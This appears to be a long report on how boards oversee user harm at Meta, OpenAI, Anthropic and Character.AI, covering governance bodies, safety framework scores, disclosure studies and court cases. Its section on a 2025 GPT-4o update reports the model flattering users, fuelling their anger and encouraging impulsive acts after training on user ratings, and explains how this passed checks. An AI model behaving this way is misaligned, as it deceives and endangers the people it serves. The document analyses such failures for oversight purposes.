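OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a stronger stated power over products than any of these committees. It belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions for letting OpenAI restructure its business. Under those conditions, the committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

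The conditions also give the committee some independence from the company. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings and receive its safety information. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, a requirement that goes further than Delaware's oversight duty.

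The committee's remit extends beyond catastrophic risks. California's agreement with OpenAI mentions reducing risks to teenagers, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said in November 2025 that its concerns included chatbots' effects on mental health. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee would receive regular reports on tests of its models and on monitoring after release. Neither the announcement nor the conditions set out what those reports must contain, so they could include every hospitalisation linked to ChatGPT or none. The committee's power to halt a release is most useful before the public has the model, whereas letters from families arrive afterwards.

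### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic's main safeguard controls who sits on its board. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company describes five trustees who have no financial interest in it and can elect and remove some of its directors. When Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees formed a majority. He has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he should be familiar with the adverse-reaction reporting rules that several of the proposed triggers are based on.

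*Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that the Trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats in early October 2026, but one of the four was vacant. That left the Trust's appointees without a majority, with three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its planned share offering, lets the Trust keep its right to elect most directors. It also gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a sound governance body but not a safety body.

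Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people presumably include users whom Claude has injured, although under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce this duty. The company's stated purpose is the "long-term benefit of humanity", and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. That purpose and expertise are better suited to decisions about catastrophic risk than to reviewing a monthly count of bad medical advice. Good directors might ask for that count anyway, but the Trust's published terms don't require management to provide it.

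### How the safety frameworks score

Developers of the most powerful models also publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median score for risk governance, which includes board oversight, was 20%.

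The companies scored lowest on having people who could challenge management. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks also don't make clear who has the final say, and use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

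These shortcomings are easier to fix than the technical ones. A company that copied its competitors' best governance practices would score 75% on governance, but doing the same for risk analysis would score only 39%. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with good but unpublished practices would score badly. They are also a year old. Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Mowshowitz reads the share-offering document as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

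A perfect score would still not bring the epilepsy letter to directors, because the frameworks address only catastrophes.

### What 1,901 incidents show about securities filings

Securities filings, which cover ordinary products as well as catastrophic risks, only partly fill this gap. Allmendinger and colleagues found that half of their 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. They sorted the incidents, and passages from the filings of 328 companies, into the same 24 risk types. Language models did most of the sorting, and their labels agreed closely with a human's in a sample of 100 incidents.

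Coverage depended heavily on the kind of harm. Filings disclosed the risk type in 67% of system failures, which include false answers and security flaws, but in only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The 2% figure has little bearing on harm to individual users, because social harms mostly fall on society at large. Bad advice about epilepsy tablets would probably count as false information, one of the better-covered types.

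A person's dependence on a chatbot would fall into a different category, "overreliance and unsafe use", where companies missed more than half of incidents. Tesla generally disclosed this risk for its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely did not disclose it for their chatbots.

A disclosed risk may concern harm to the company rather than to users. Of 383 disclosed incidents in the study's category for AI safety, failures and limitations, 245 were matched to passages that named only the company as the victim. Companies also rarely updated their warnings after someone was hurt. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to a change in the warnings that referred to the product, technology or harm involved.

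Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance in 58% of incidents where they provided the AI system, but in 24% of incidents where they only deployed one. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can leave out the ways AI fails. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72.

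The result doesn't depend much on how strictly the researchers matched risks. If any AI harm in a company's filings had counted as a match, 26% of incidents would still have counted as undisclosed. A more serious limit is that the sample includes only companies that file with the US securities regulator, so it excludes OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The databases also rely on news coverage, and directors may have heard more or less than investors did.

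### What shareholders have asked Meta for

In earlier proposals, shareholders repeatedly asked Meta for targets and figures that would show whether it was reducing harm to children. In 2026, shareholders asked the board to study whether executives' pay should depend partly on child safety. ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors, argued that executives had known of the damage for nearly a decade without acting to protect children, and cited a $375 million outcome in New Mexico that March. PRI's *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program* presents the proposal as good for Meta's long-term value.

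Meta's board replied that existing pay arrangements already encouraged executives to pursue the company's priorities. All the shareholder proposals failed, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes, so *Meta AGM Results* recalculated the figures without his shares:

| Proposal, May 2026 | Support | Support without Zuckerberg's shares |
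|---|---|---|
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control also went against the child-safety proposal, so his control doesn't fully explain its defeat. Some investors may have worried that a child-safety bonus would reward executives for finding less harm. The bonus also would not have affected Zuckerberg, who takes a $1 salary and no bonus.

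Shareholder proposals about information have won more support. In 2022, 35% of independent shareholders supported an outside assessment of how well Meta's audit and risk committee was working, according to the campaign group Eko, but the company did not act on it. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights also wanted employees to be able to report problems to the committee anonymously. That would have given directors warnings that management had not edited, which a pay formula cannot do.

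Proxy advisers, the firms that recommend to large investors how to vote, have addressed AI cautiously. Glass Lewis supported the 2022 proposal. Under its 2025 US guidelines, it could oppose directors if poor oversight of AI caused material harm to shareholders, but otherwise it would generally not base recommendations on AI oversight. A death that never affected the share price would therefore not count. Glass Lewis has said it will stop issuing its standard voting recommendations in 2027, so its policy may have little time to influence boards.

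### The published terms against what a board needs

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have published relatively detailed terms for the bodies discussed here. The table compares those terms with the design proposed for the example company.

| What directors need | Meta's committee | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear responsibility for user safety | Yes, as "product compliance" among many other duties | Yes, as part of safety and security | No; the Trust elects directors |
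| Regular measures of harm | None specified | Reports on monitoring after release, with unspecified contents | None specified |
| Triggers between meetings | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| A line that avoids the chief executive | Internal audit and a staff complaints channel; an outside assessor for privacy only | The chair observes company board meetings and receives safety information | None specified |
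| Power to stop a product | Not given to the committee | Can halt a release | Indirect, by replacing directors |
| Main concern | Legal compliance | Model safety, including some everyday harm | Long-term and catastrophic risk |

None of the three sets of terms contains a requirement such as telling the chair within 24 hours of a death. The companies may have such rules internally. Outsiders can't see the board's agendas, papers or minutes, so they don't know how many confirmed cases directors have heard about, how long the directors discussed those cases, or whether they have ever overruled management on user safety. Outsiders also can't see which safety proposals management declined. Anthropic's trust agreement is private too.

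US senators have had to ask for this kind of information by letter. In February 2026, Senator Britt's office published questions asking Meta, among other things, how it considers internal warnings based on evidence of harm to users (Office of Senator Britt, 2026). Most of what the public knows about such warnings has come from lawsuits and former employees, usually years later.

Companies could disclose much more without publishing a board paper. Without identifying any user, a proxy statement could state whether directors receive a count of level 3 cases, how many urgent notices they received that year, how often they met the head of safety alone, and who checked the figures. Disclosure might also affect companies' behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But federal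 rules already required mines to record injuries, so a chatbot company would also need to publish the number of signals it reviewed, as in the specimen.

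## Whether warnings changed decisions at Meta

Leaks and lawsuits have made public an unusually large number of Meta's internal documents about harm to users. For some warnings, these documents show who received them and what the recipients decided. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls most of the shareholder votes. A warning that reached him had therefore reached one director, but it may not have reached the independent directors who are supposed to supervise him.

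Those directors had a formal reason to ask about harm during part of this period, because its 2018 charter still required the audit committee to review harm every year. The company, named Facebook until October 2021, has not published what the committee received.

### Hiding like counts

In November 2019 Facebook announced Project Daisy, a test that hid like counts on other people's posts but let users see those on their own. It was meant to make teenagers less anxious about likes, though internal documents also mention improving the company's reputation. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper from two Harvard research centres, reconstructs the project from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021.

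The company tested the change widely on Instagram, but on Facebook only in Australia. The ranges are confidence intervals.

| Measure | Change on Instagram | Change on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | −0.23% (± 2.29) |
| Adverts shown in the feed | −0.06% (± 0.19) | −0.29% (± 0.27) |
| Clicks on adverts | −0.92% (± 0.30) | −0.43% (± 0.31) |

The press reported that Instagram's 2019 sales were about $20 billion. Based on that figure, the revenue loss would have been about $200 million a year, but could have been from $20 million to $380 million. Teenagers on both services reported "positive impacts on themselves, and on others". Users also found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and many disliked that.

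The researchers tentatively recommended launching the change on Instagram. They called this "a judgment call" because their findings did not strongly support it, and they counted the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics in its favour. They recommended dropping the change on Facebook, where older users cared little about likes. Teenagers on Facebook had responded much as those on Instagram had, but they made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, so they hardly affected the overall result.

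Instagram planned to launch a feature for hiding likes on March 3, 2020, but did not. A later document gave the options of launching after more research and adjustments or blocking the launch because the project had missed commercial targets. Instagram released the feature in May 2021, 14 months late, as a setting that users had to turn on. It explained that hiding likes was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others". That is a reasonable argument for giving adults a choice, but a weaker one for anxious 14-year-olds, many of whom would never look for the setting.

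The documents do not show who made the final decision. The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* quotes a former employee who believed that nothing with such consequences for advertising revenue would pass without approval from the senior team, "namely Mark". The employee was describing how the company usually worked, so Zuckerberg probably approved the outcome, but the quote is not a record that he did.

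### The request for more well-being staff

In August 2021 Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, asked Zuckerberg for more investment in work on addiction, self-harm and bullying. According to the same Harvard paper, which relies on CNN's reporting, Zuckerberg refused on the grounds that staffing was "too constrained". He had already rejected a 2019 proposal to disable beauty filters, although the head of Instagram and three other senior figures supported it.

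In both cases the warning reached the person with the most power to act on it, so poor reporting does not explain the result. The refusals don't prove indifference. Departments routinely ask for more staff, and the published accounts of this request do not show how many people already worked on well-being or whether the team grew later. JURIST's *NYT and WSJ* (2023) quotes Meta's general response to the states' 2023 lawsuit over young users. The company said it had more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their parents, and that the complaint relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents".

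### Making teenagers' accounts private

Only approved followers can see the posts of a private Instagram account, so private accounts are harder for predatory adults to find and approach. LegalReader, citing a plaintiffs' brief in a federal lawsuit, reports that in 2020 Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended making teenagers' accounts private by default. Most of the brief became public in November 2025.

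The growth team objected. It estimated that the change would make Instagram lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a campaign group's summary of the brief. After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* cites another figure from the brief, 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. If private accounts had prevented only a tenth of those, they would have prevented about 130 unwanted interactions a year for every monthly user Instagram lost. The calculation is rough, but a board could have used one like it to decide whether the growth was worth the harm.

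The company shelved the proposal. In July 2021 it announced that accounts of users under 16 would be private by default. *Meta's failure to prevent child sexual exploitation 'systemic,' expert testifies* (Yuan, 2026) reports that one employee asked why, because the change would "likely smash engagement". Teen Accounts, launched in 2024, extended the private default to 16- and 17-year-olds. The Tech Oversight Project dates privacy by default to 2024, omitting the 2021 change, which makes Meta look slower than it was.

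Meta had other warnings during these years. According to Yuan, a 2020 document found that 500,000 underage Instagram accounts a day had inappropriate interactions in English-speaking markets alone. An internal audit in 2022 allegedly found that in one day Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults for teenagers to follow.

Brian Levine, a computer scientist who testified for New Mexico at a trial in February 2026, said the safety options available to Meta were "not advanced computer science". Meta's lawyer, Leslie Pope, showed the jury a timeline of safety measures since 2012 and pointed out that Meta had made teenagers' accounts private. She noted that in six hours of testimony Levine had not named any company that did better. He answered that he was there to evaluate Meta on its own. Meta may have done more than its competitors and still have taken a year or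 more to adopt a measure that five of its own teams supported.

### Seventeen violations before suspension

Vaishnavi Jayakumar joined Meta in 2020 and became Instagram's head of safety and well-being. She testified that an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before Instagram suspended it at the 17th. She called this "a very, very high strike threshold" by any measure across the industry. Lawyers showed the New Mexico jury an internal document with the same number.

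Many headlines described the 17-strike threshold as a policy on sex trafficking, and *Meta had a 17-strike policy for sex trafficking, former safety leader claims* quotes the brief's phrase "trafficking of humans for sex". Jayakumar's own example was prostitution and solicitation. The categories overlap, but an account that advertises sex may belong to an adult acting alone, so it is unclear how many traffickers benefited from the threshold.

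Meta told USA Today that it now removes accounts involved in human exploitation after one strike. It is unclear when Meta made this change or whether Jayakumar's objections contributed to it. She also testified that Instagram gave users no simple way to report child sexual abuse material, and that she had raised this problem several times.

A board could easily miss a rule like this. If a quarterly paper reported that Instagram had suspended 10,000 accounts for solicitation, directors would probably take that as a sign of strict enforcement. They would learn otherwise only if the paper also said how many violations it took to suspend an account.

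### Who saw the warnings

The table separates what reached staff from what reached Zuckerberg and the independent directors. It includes the survey figures that Arturo Bejar emailed to the company's leaders in 2021.

| Warning | Staff and executives | Zuckerberg | Independent directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' anxiety about like counts | Researchers and product leaders | Probably | No public evidence |
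| Need for more well-being staff | Clegg and the teams concerned | Yes, and he refused | No public evidence |
| Risks of public accounts for teenagers | Five teams in favour, growth team against | Unclear | No public evidence |
| Threshold of 17 violations | Head of safety and well-being | Unclear | No public evidence |
| Bejar's survey figures | Several senior executives | Sent to him, and he did not reply | No public evidence |

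Bejar also sent his email to Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer and a board member. So two directors received it, but both were executives the board was supposed to oversee.

The independent directors may have known more than the last column shows. Most of these documents come from lawsuits by states, school districts and families, who have to prove what the company knew. Their lawyers can do that with an employee's email and have little reason to publish board papers. The shareholders who sued over Cambridge Analytica had to show what directors knew, but that case settled for $190 million before most witnesses had testified.

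### The 2019 order as a test of reporting to directors

The government specified what privacy information Facebook's board must receive. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion penalty against the company for breaking an earlier privacy order, and a new order, which a court approved in April 2020. The new order required a privacy committee of independent directors, whom an ordinary majority could not remove. An outside assessor had to examine the company's privacy programme every two years and report to the committee every quarter. Zuckerberg and the company's privacy compliance officers each had to certify compliance to the commission and faced personal penalties for certifying falsely.

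This clearly changed what directors received. Meta's committee charter has detailed rules for reporting on privacy and almost none on young users, as described earlier. Meta also says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, but neither the rules nor the spending shows that users' privacy improved.

In May 2023 the commission alleged that Meta had not fully complied. It accused the company of misleading parents about whom their children could contact through its Messenger Kids app, and of misrepresenting how much private data some app developers could still obtain. It also cited weaknesses that the assessor had found in the privacy programme. The commission proposed to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme complied. Meta called the move a political stunt and sued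 to stop it. The changes do not appear to have taken effect.

The allegations partly count against the order, since the weaknesses persisted while directors were receiving reports. But the order was designed to have an assessor outside management's control find such weaknesses and to make sure the regulator learned of them, and both happened. The Messenger Kids problem also began before the order took effect, so better board reports could not have prevented it. Judging the order fairly would require knowing what the committee did after reading the assessor's reports, and those discussions are private.

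Shareholders alleged that directors had overpaid the commission in the deal to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability (Insurance Journal, 2025). Their lawsuit was settled without a ruling on that allegation.

### The 2026 cases

Meta faced several trials in 2026, including one in Tennessee state court that was under way in early August. The table covers four other cases. Three concerned harm to young people. The fourth concerned privacy and brought the largest award.

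| Case | Result | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury penalty of $375 million in March, and a further $567 million from the judge in August | Meta has said it will appeal |
| Los Angeles, one young woman | Jury award of $6 million in March against Meta and YouTube | Both companies appealed in July |
| Federal trial of claims by the states | Settled in August for up to about $17 billion, without a verdict | The judge approved the settlement |
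| New Mexico, privacy | Judgment of $25 billion in October | Meta plans to appeal, and the judge has yet to rule on further remedies |

In the child safety case, the jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). In August the judge found that the design of Facebook and Instagram had also created a public nuisance. He concluded that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had contributed to depression, self-harm and suicide risk among young people. Most of the $567 million Meta was ordered to pay will fund treatment. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it had been open about the difficulty of removing harmful content and people.

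In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley said she became addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June. The award is tiny for companies of this size, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

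The states' trial began in Oakland on August 18 and ended in a settlement eight days later. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), so the case produced no finding about what anyone at the company knew. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, which probably includes a separate deal with Texas worth about $1 billion. Roughly $5 billion of the money depends on whether competitors accept similar terms.

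The October judgment concerned what Facebook told users about their personal data, rather than child safety. This included the data that Cambridge Analytica obtained from about 87 million profiles. A jury found nearly 43.9 million violations. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219.5 billion, but Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. News reports differ on the scope of the verdict. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that it also covered misleading statements about misinformation and hate speech, but Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that jurors rejected the claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content.

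Meta's lawyers argued that the state had not shown the statements harmed anyone in New Mexico and that the penalty should be at most about $3.4 billion. The size of the award surprised Peter Ormerod, a law professor whom Schuettler interviewed, because earlier settlements over Cambridge Analytica were much smaller. An appeal could take three or four years, while interest adds about $10.3 million a day.

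Mathew's ruling contains the clearest court finding on an ignored warning. According to Hendricks, the judge identified 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, many by Zuckerberg or Sandberg, and found that Facebook continued to make its promises after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them. A board paper comparing each public promise with the staff's view of whether the company was keeping it would have exposed the problem.

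### What made Meta change

A change that follows a warning may have another cause. For each change, the table below lists an earlier internal warning and an outside event close to the date of the change.

| Change | Earlier internal warning or research | Outside event |
|---|---|---|
| Option to hide like counts, May 2021 | Project Daisy tests, finished by early 2020 | None with a deadline, though staff expected praise from the press |
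| Private accounts by default under 16, July 2021 | Recommendation by five teams, 2020 | A UK children's privacy code took full effect in September 2021 |
| Child safety task force, 2023 | Estimate of 500,000 accounts a day, 2020 | Wall Street Journal investigation, June 2023 |
| Private accounts by default for all under 18, 2024 | Recommendation by five teams, 2020 | Lawsuits by dozens of states, late 2023 |
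| Like counts hidden from teenagers by default, agreed in August 2026 | Project Daisy tests | Settlement of the states' trial |

Internal research influenced what Meta changed. Its staff designed and tested hidden like counts years before any attorney general asked for them. Outside pressure seems to have had more influence on when Meta acted and whether the protection was on by default. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) states that teenagers will not see like counts by default. Meta had planned to launch much the same feature in 2020 but did not, and it had considered blocking the launch because the feature missed commercial targets.

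The evidence that warnings changed Meta's decisions is strongest for the 2023 task force and the 2026 settlement. Pope told the New Mexico jury that Meta formed the task force after the Journal's article, and suggested that people would want a company to take criticism seriously whatever its source. Levine replied that he and the reporter had found the problems within minutes. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) quotes James Speta, a law professor, who attributes the settlement to the growing number of lawsuits, Meta's losses in New Mexico and Los Angeles, and parents' anger.

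The private default for under-16s is harder to explain. The UK code told online services to give children high privacy settings by default, and Meta announced its change about five weeks before the code took full effect. YouTube and TikTok also announced changes for teenagers that summer, which suggests a shared outside cause. But the code did not apply in most of the countries where Meta made the change, so the five teams' recommendation may have persuaded executives to go further than the law required. The like-count option, which Meta released in a weak form, is the best example of internal research leading to a change without a legal deadline.

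Lawsuits give a biased picture of how companies treat warnings. Suppose a company's staff raise 200 warnings in a year and executives act properly on 160 of them. Lawyers for injured users will look for the other 40, because a warning that prevents harm gives no one a reason to sue. The documents they file could then suggest that executives ignored every warning. As an example in Meta's favor, Pope told the jury that Meta made millions of reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2019, while Apple made 205.

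The court record shows that some serious warnings failed to change Meta's decisions for years, even when senior people supported them, but it can't show what share of warnings the company acted on. The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* found 70 distinct recommendations in 19 leaked studies of teenagers. Someone with access to Meta's records could get a better measure by counting how many of these the company adopted, and when.

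Even that count would miss warnings that might have come from cancelled research. According to The Tech Oversight Project, Meta halted a study in which people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness. An employee asked whether keeping bad results secret would look like what tobacco companies did with cigarettes. Meta has said it stopped the study because its method was flawed. If a company can end a study when early results look bad, directors should see a list of cancelled research as well as declined proposals.

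The 2026 settlement adds an independent auditor to check Meta's figures. The auditor will have access to raw data, internal documents and staff, and can take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The published summaries do not mention any report to Meta's directors, so the independent directors should ask to receive the auditor's findings when the states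 do.

Those findings would help directors question Zuckerberg but would not let them overrule him for long. If the independent directors had seen the 2020 proposal for private accounts, they could have asked why the growth team's estimate outweighed the advice of five other teams, and they could have voted for the change. Zuckerberg could then have used his majority of shareholder votes to replace them. The privacy committee's members had some protection against removal because a regulator had demanded it, but directors who pressed for teenagers' safety had none.

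## What is known of harm decisions at chatbot companies

Outsiders know less about decisions at chatbot companies than about those at Meta's social networks. Much of the record is company statements, press reports and allegations that no court has tested. Still, it shows roughly when managers could have told their directors about a danger in four cases at three companies.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

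On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, behavior that AI researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

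Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage flattery, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

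The favourable results were weaker evidence than they looked because the user trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and the new training had rewarded the model for good ratings. A model trained this way would probably do well in such a trial whether or not it was good for people. The expert testers were a more independent check because they did not rely on users' approval.

OpenAI reversed the decision quickly. By Sunday, April 27, the company had realized that something was wrong, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Telling the directors first would probably not have made this faster.

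OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a release even if user trials go well. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give testers' impressions more weight. Its account doesn't mention the board or estimate how many people the update harmed.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

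The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that the suspect had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

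O’Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had examined the account, but the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required before it would contact the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

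Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. Bond (2026) reported both sides' accounts of the decision in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. No court has ruled on which account is correct.

| Question | The plaintiffs' allegations | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
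| What did the investigators conclude? | The messages "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" | The company identified no credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided against telling the police? | Chris Lehane, head of global affairs, or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane had no part in it, and the investigators do not report to him |
| Why? | To protect the company's image | The case did not meet the criteria, and public relations played no part |

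The allegation about Altman matters most here because he is also a director, so if it is true, one board member knew about the account in June 2025. Bond quotes a denial from chief strategy officer Jason Kwon that does not mention Altman but reveals that the investigations team and the legal department both report to Kwon. That arrangement lets one executive block two routes to the board, a weakness that Star Entertainment's structure also had, but it doesn't show that Kwon suppressed anything.

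It is also uncertain whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. According to The Wall Street Journal, local officers had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They could have learned something new about her intentions from an OpenAI report, but nobody can know what they would have done with it.

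Reporting more users to the police also has drawbacks. Suppose reviewers at the example company worry about 1,000 users a year, one of whom will go on to attack someone. If the company reported them all, it would send police to 999 people who were never going to hurt anyone, and some users in distress would stop confiding in the chatbot. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs privacy and the distress of unnecessary police visits against the risk of violence. That concern is reasonable, but it is about where to set the threshold for reporting, and directors can review that decision.

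### What OpenAI changed after the attack

OpenAI's old criteria for reporting an account required signs of a credible and imminent plan. The new ones allow for a user who never mentions the target, method or timing of an attack but may still be about to commit one. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025. The company also promised Canadian police a direct contact, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

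According to the same letter, OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so at least some of this work started before the attack. O'Leary doesn't say when OpenAI made the change that would have caught Van Rootselaar's account. If it was before February 2026, the company could have rechecked old bans against the new criteria and found her messages in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check. A board that approves a lower threshold should ask management to apply it to past cases too.

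In April 2026 OpenAI described a further stage in which investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria. It still promises to notify the police only when a risk to others is "imminent and credible". None of these commitments gives directors a role. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants governments to set the threshold instead, through one national standard on when AI companies must alert the authorities (Fortune, 2026). A legal threshold would also help directors, because failing to report a case that met it would break the law, and their oversight duty covers breaches of law.

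### Meta's rules on romantic talk with minors

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. The document treated "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child as acceptable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies.

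The company had written this danger down, so nobody needed a classifier or a complaint to find it. The failure is harder to explain than OpenAI's because several departments whose job included spotting such problems had approved the text. Perhaps each department read only the parts that concerned it, or assumed that another had checked the examples about children.

New Mexico later alleged, in a filing made public in January 2026, that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected safety staff's recommendations for stricter limits on chatbots' sexual conversations with minors. Meta accused the state of picking out documents to give a misleading picture. If the allegation is true, the staff's warning reached a director, as several warnings about Instagram had, but we can't infer from it what the independent directors knew.

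Two months before the Reuters report, Meta's board had made its audit and privacy committee responsible for both generative AI and young users. The committee could therefore have asked for the rules on how chatbots treat children. It needed a short extract quoting every rule that mentioned minors. A 200-page document would have been no use to it, nor would a summary stating that the rules protected minors.

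### Character.AI, from first lawsuit to bankruptcy

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played fictional characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, that February. She alleged that he had become attached to one of its chatbots and had told it about his suicidal thoughts. If so, software that flags such conversations might have alerted the company before he died.

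Character.AI announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued. After two families in Texas sued in December 2024, it announced a separate model for users under 18. In October 2025 it decided to end open-ended chat for minors, citing news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons, and the ban took effect in late November. Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with the company and Google in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

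The company closed open-ended chat to minors 13 months after the first lawsuit. The smaller measures may have been sensible at first, because a single complaint contains only allegations and some teenagers presumably used the service without harm. That argument weakened as more families sued. The bankruptcy does not show whether the company acted too slowly, because closing the chat to minors also meant giving up part of its audience.

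### Which triggers would have reached directors

The table applies the triggers proposed for the example company to the four cases. The last column covers only what is public.

| Case | Earliest known signal | What the company did | Trigger, and when it would have applied | Evidence about directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts, before April 24, 2025 | Launched the update and began withdrawing it four days later | None | None |
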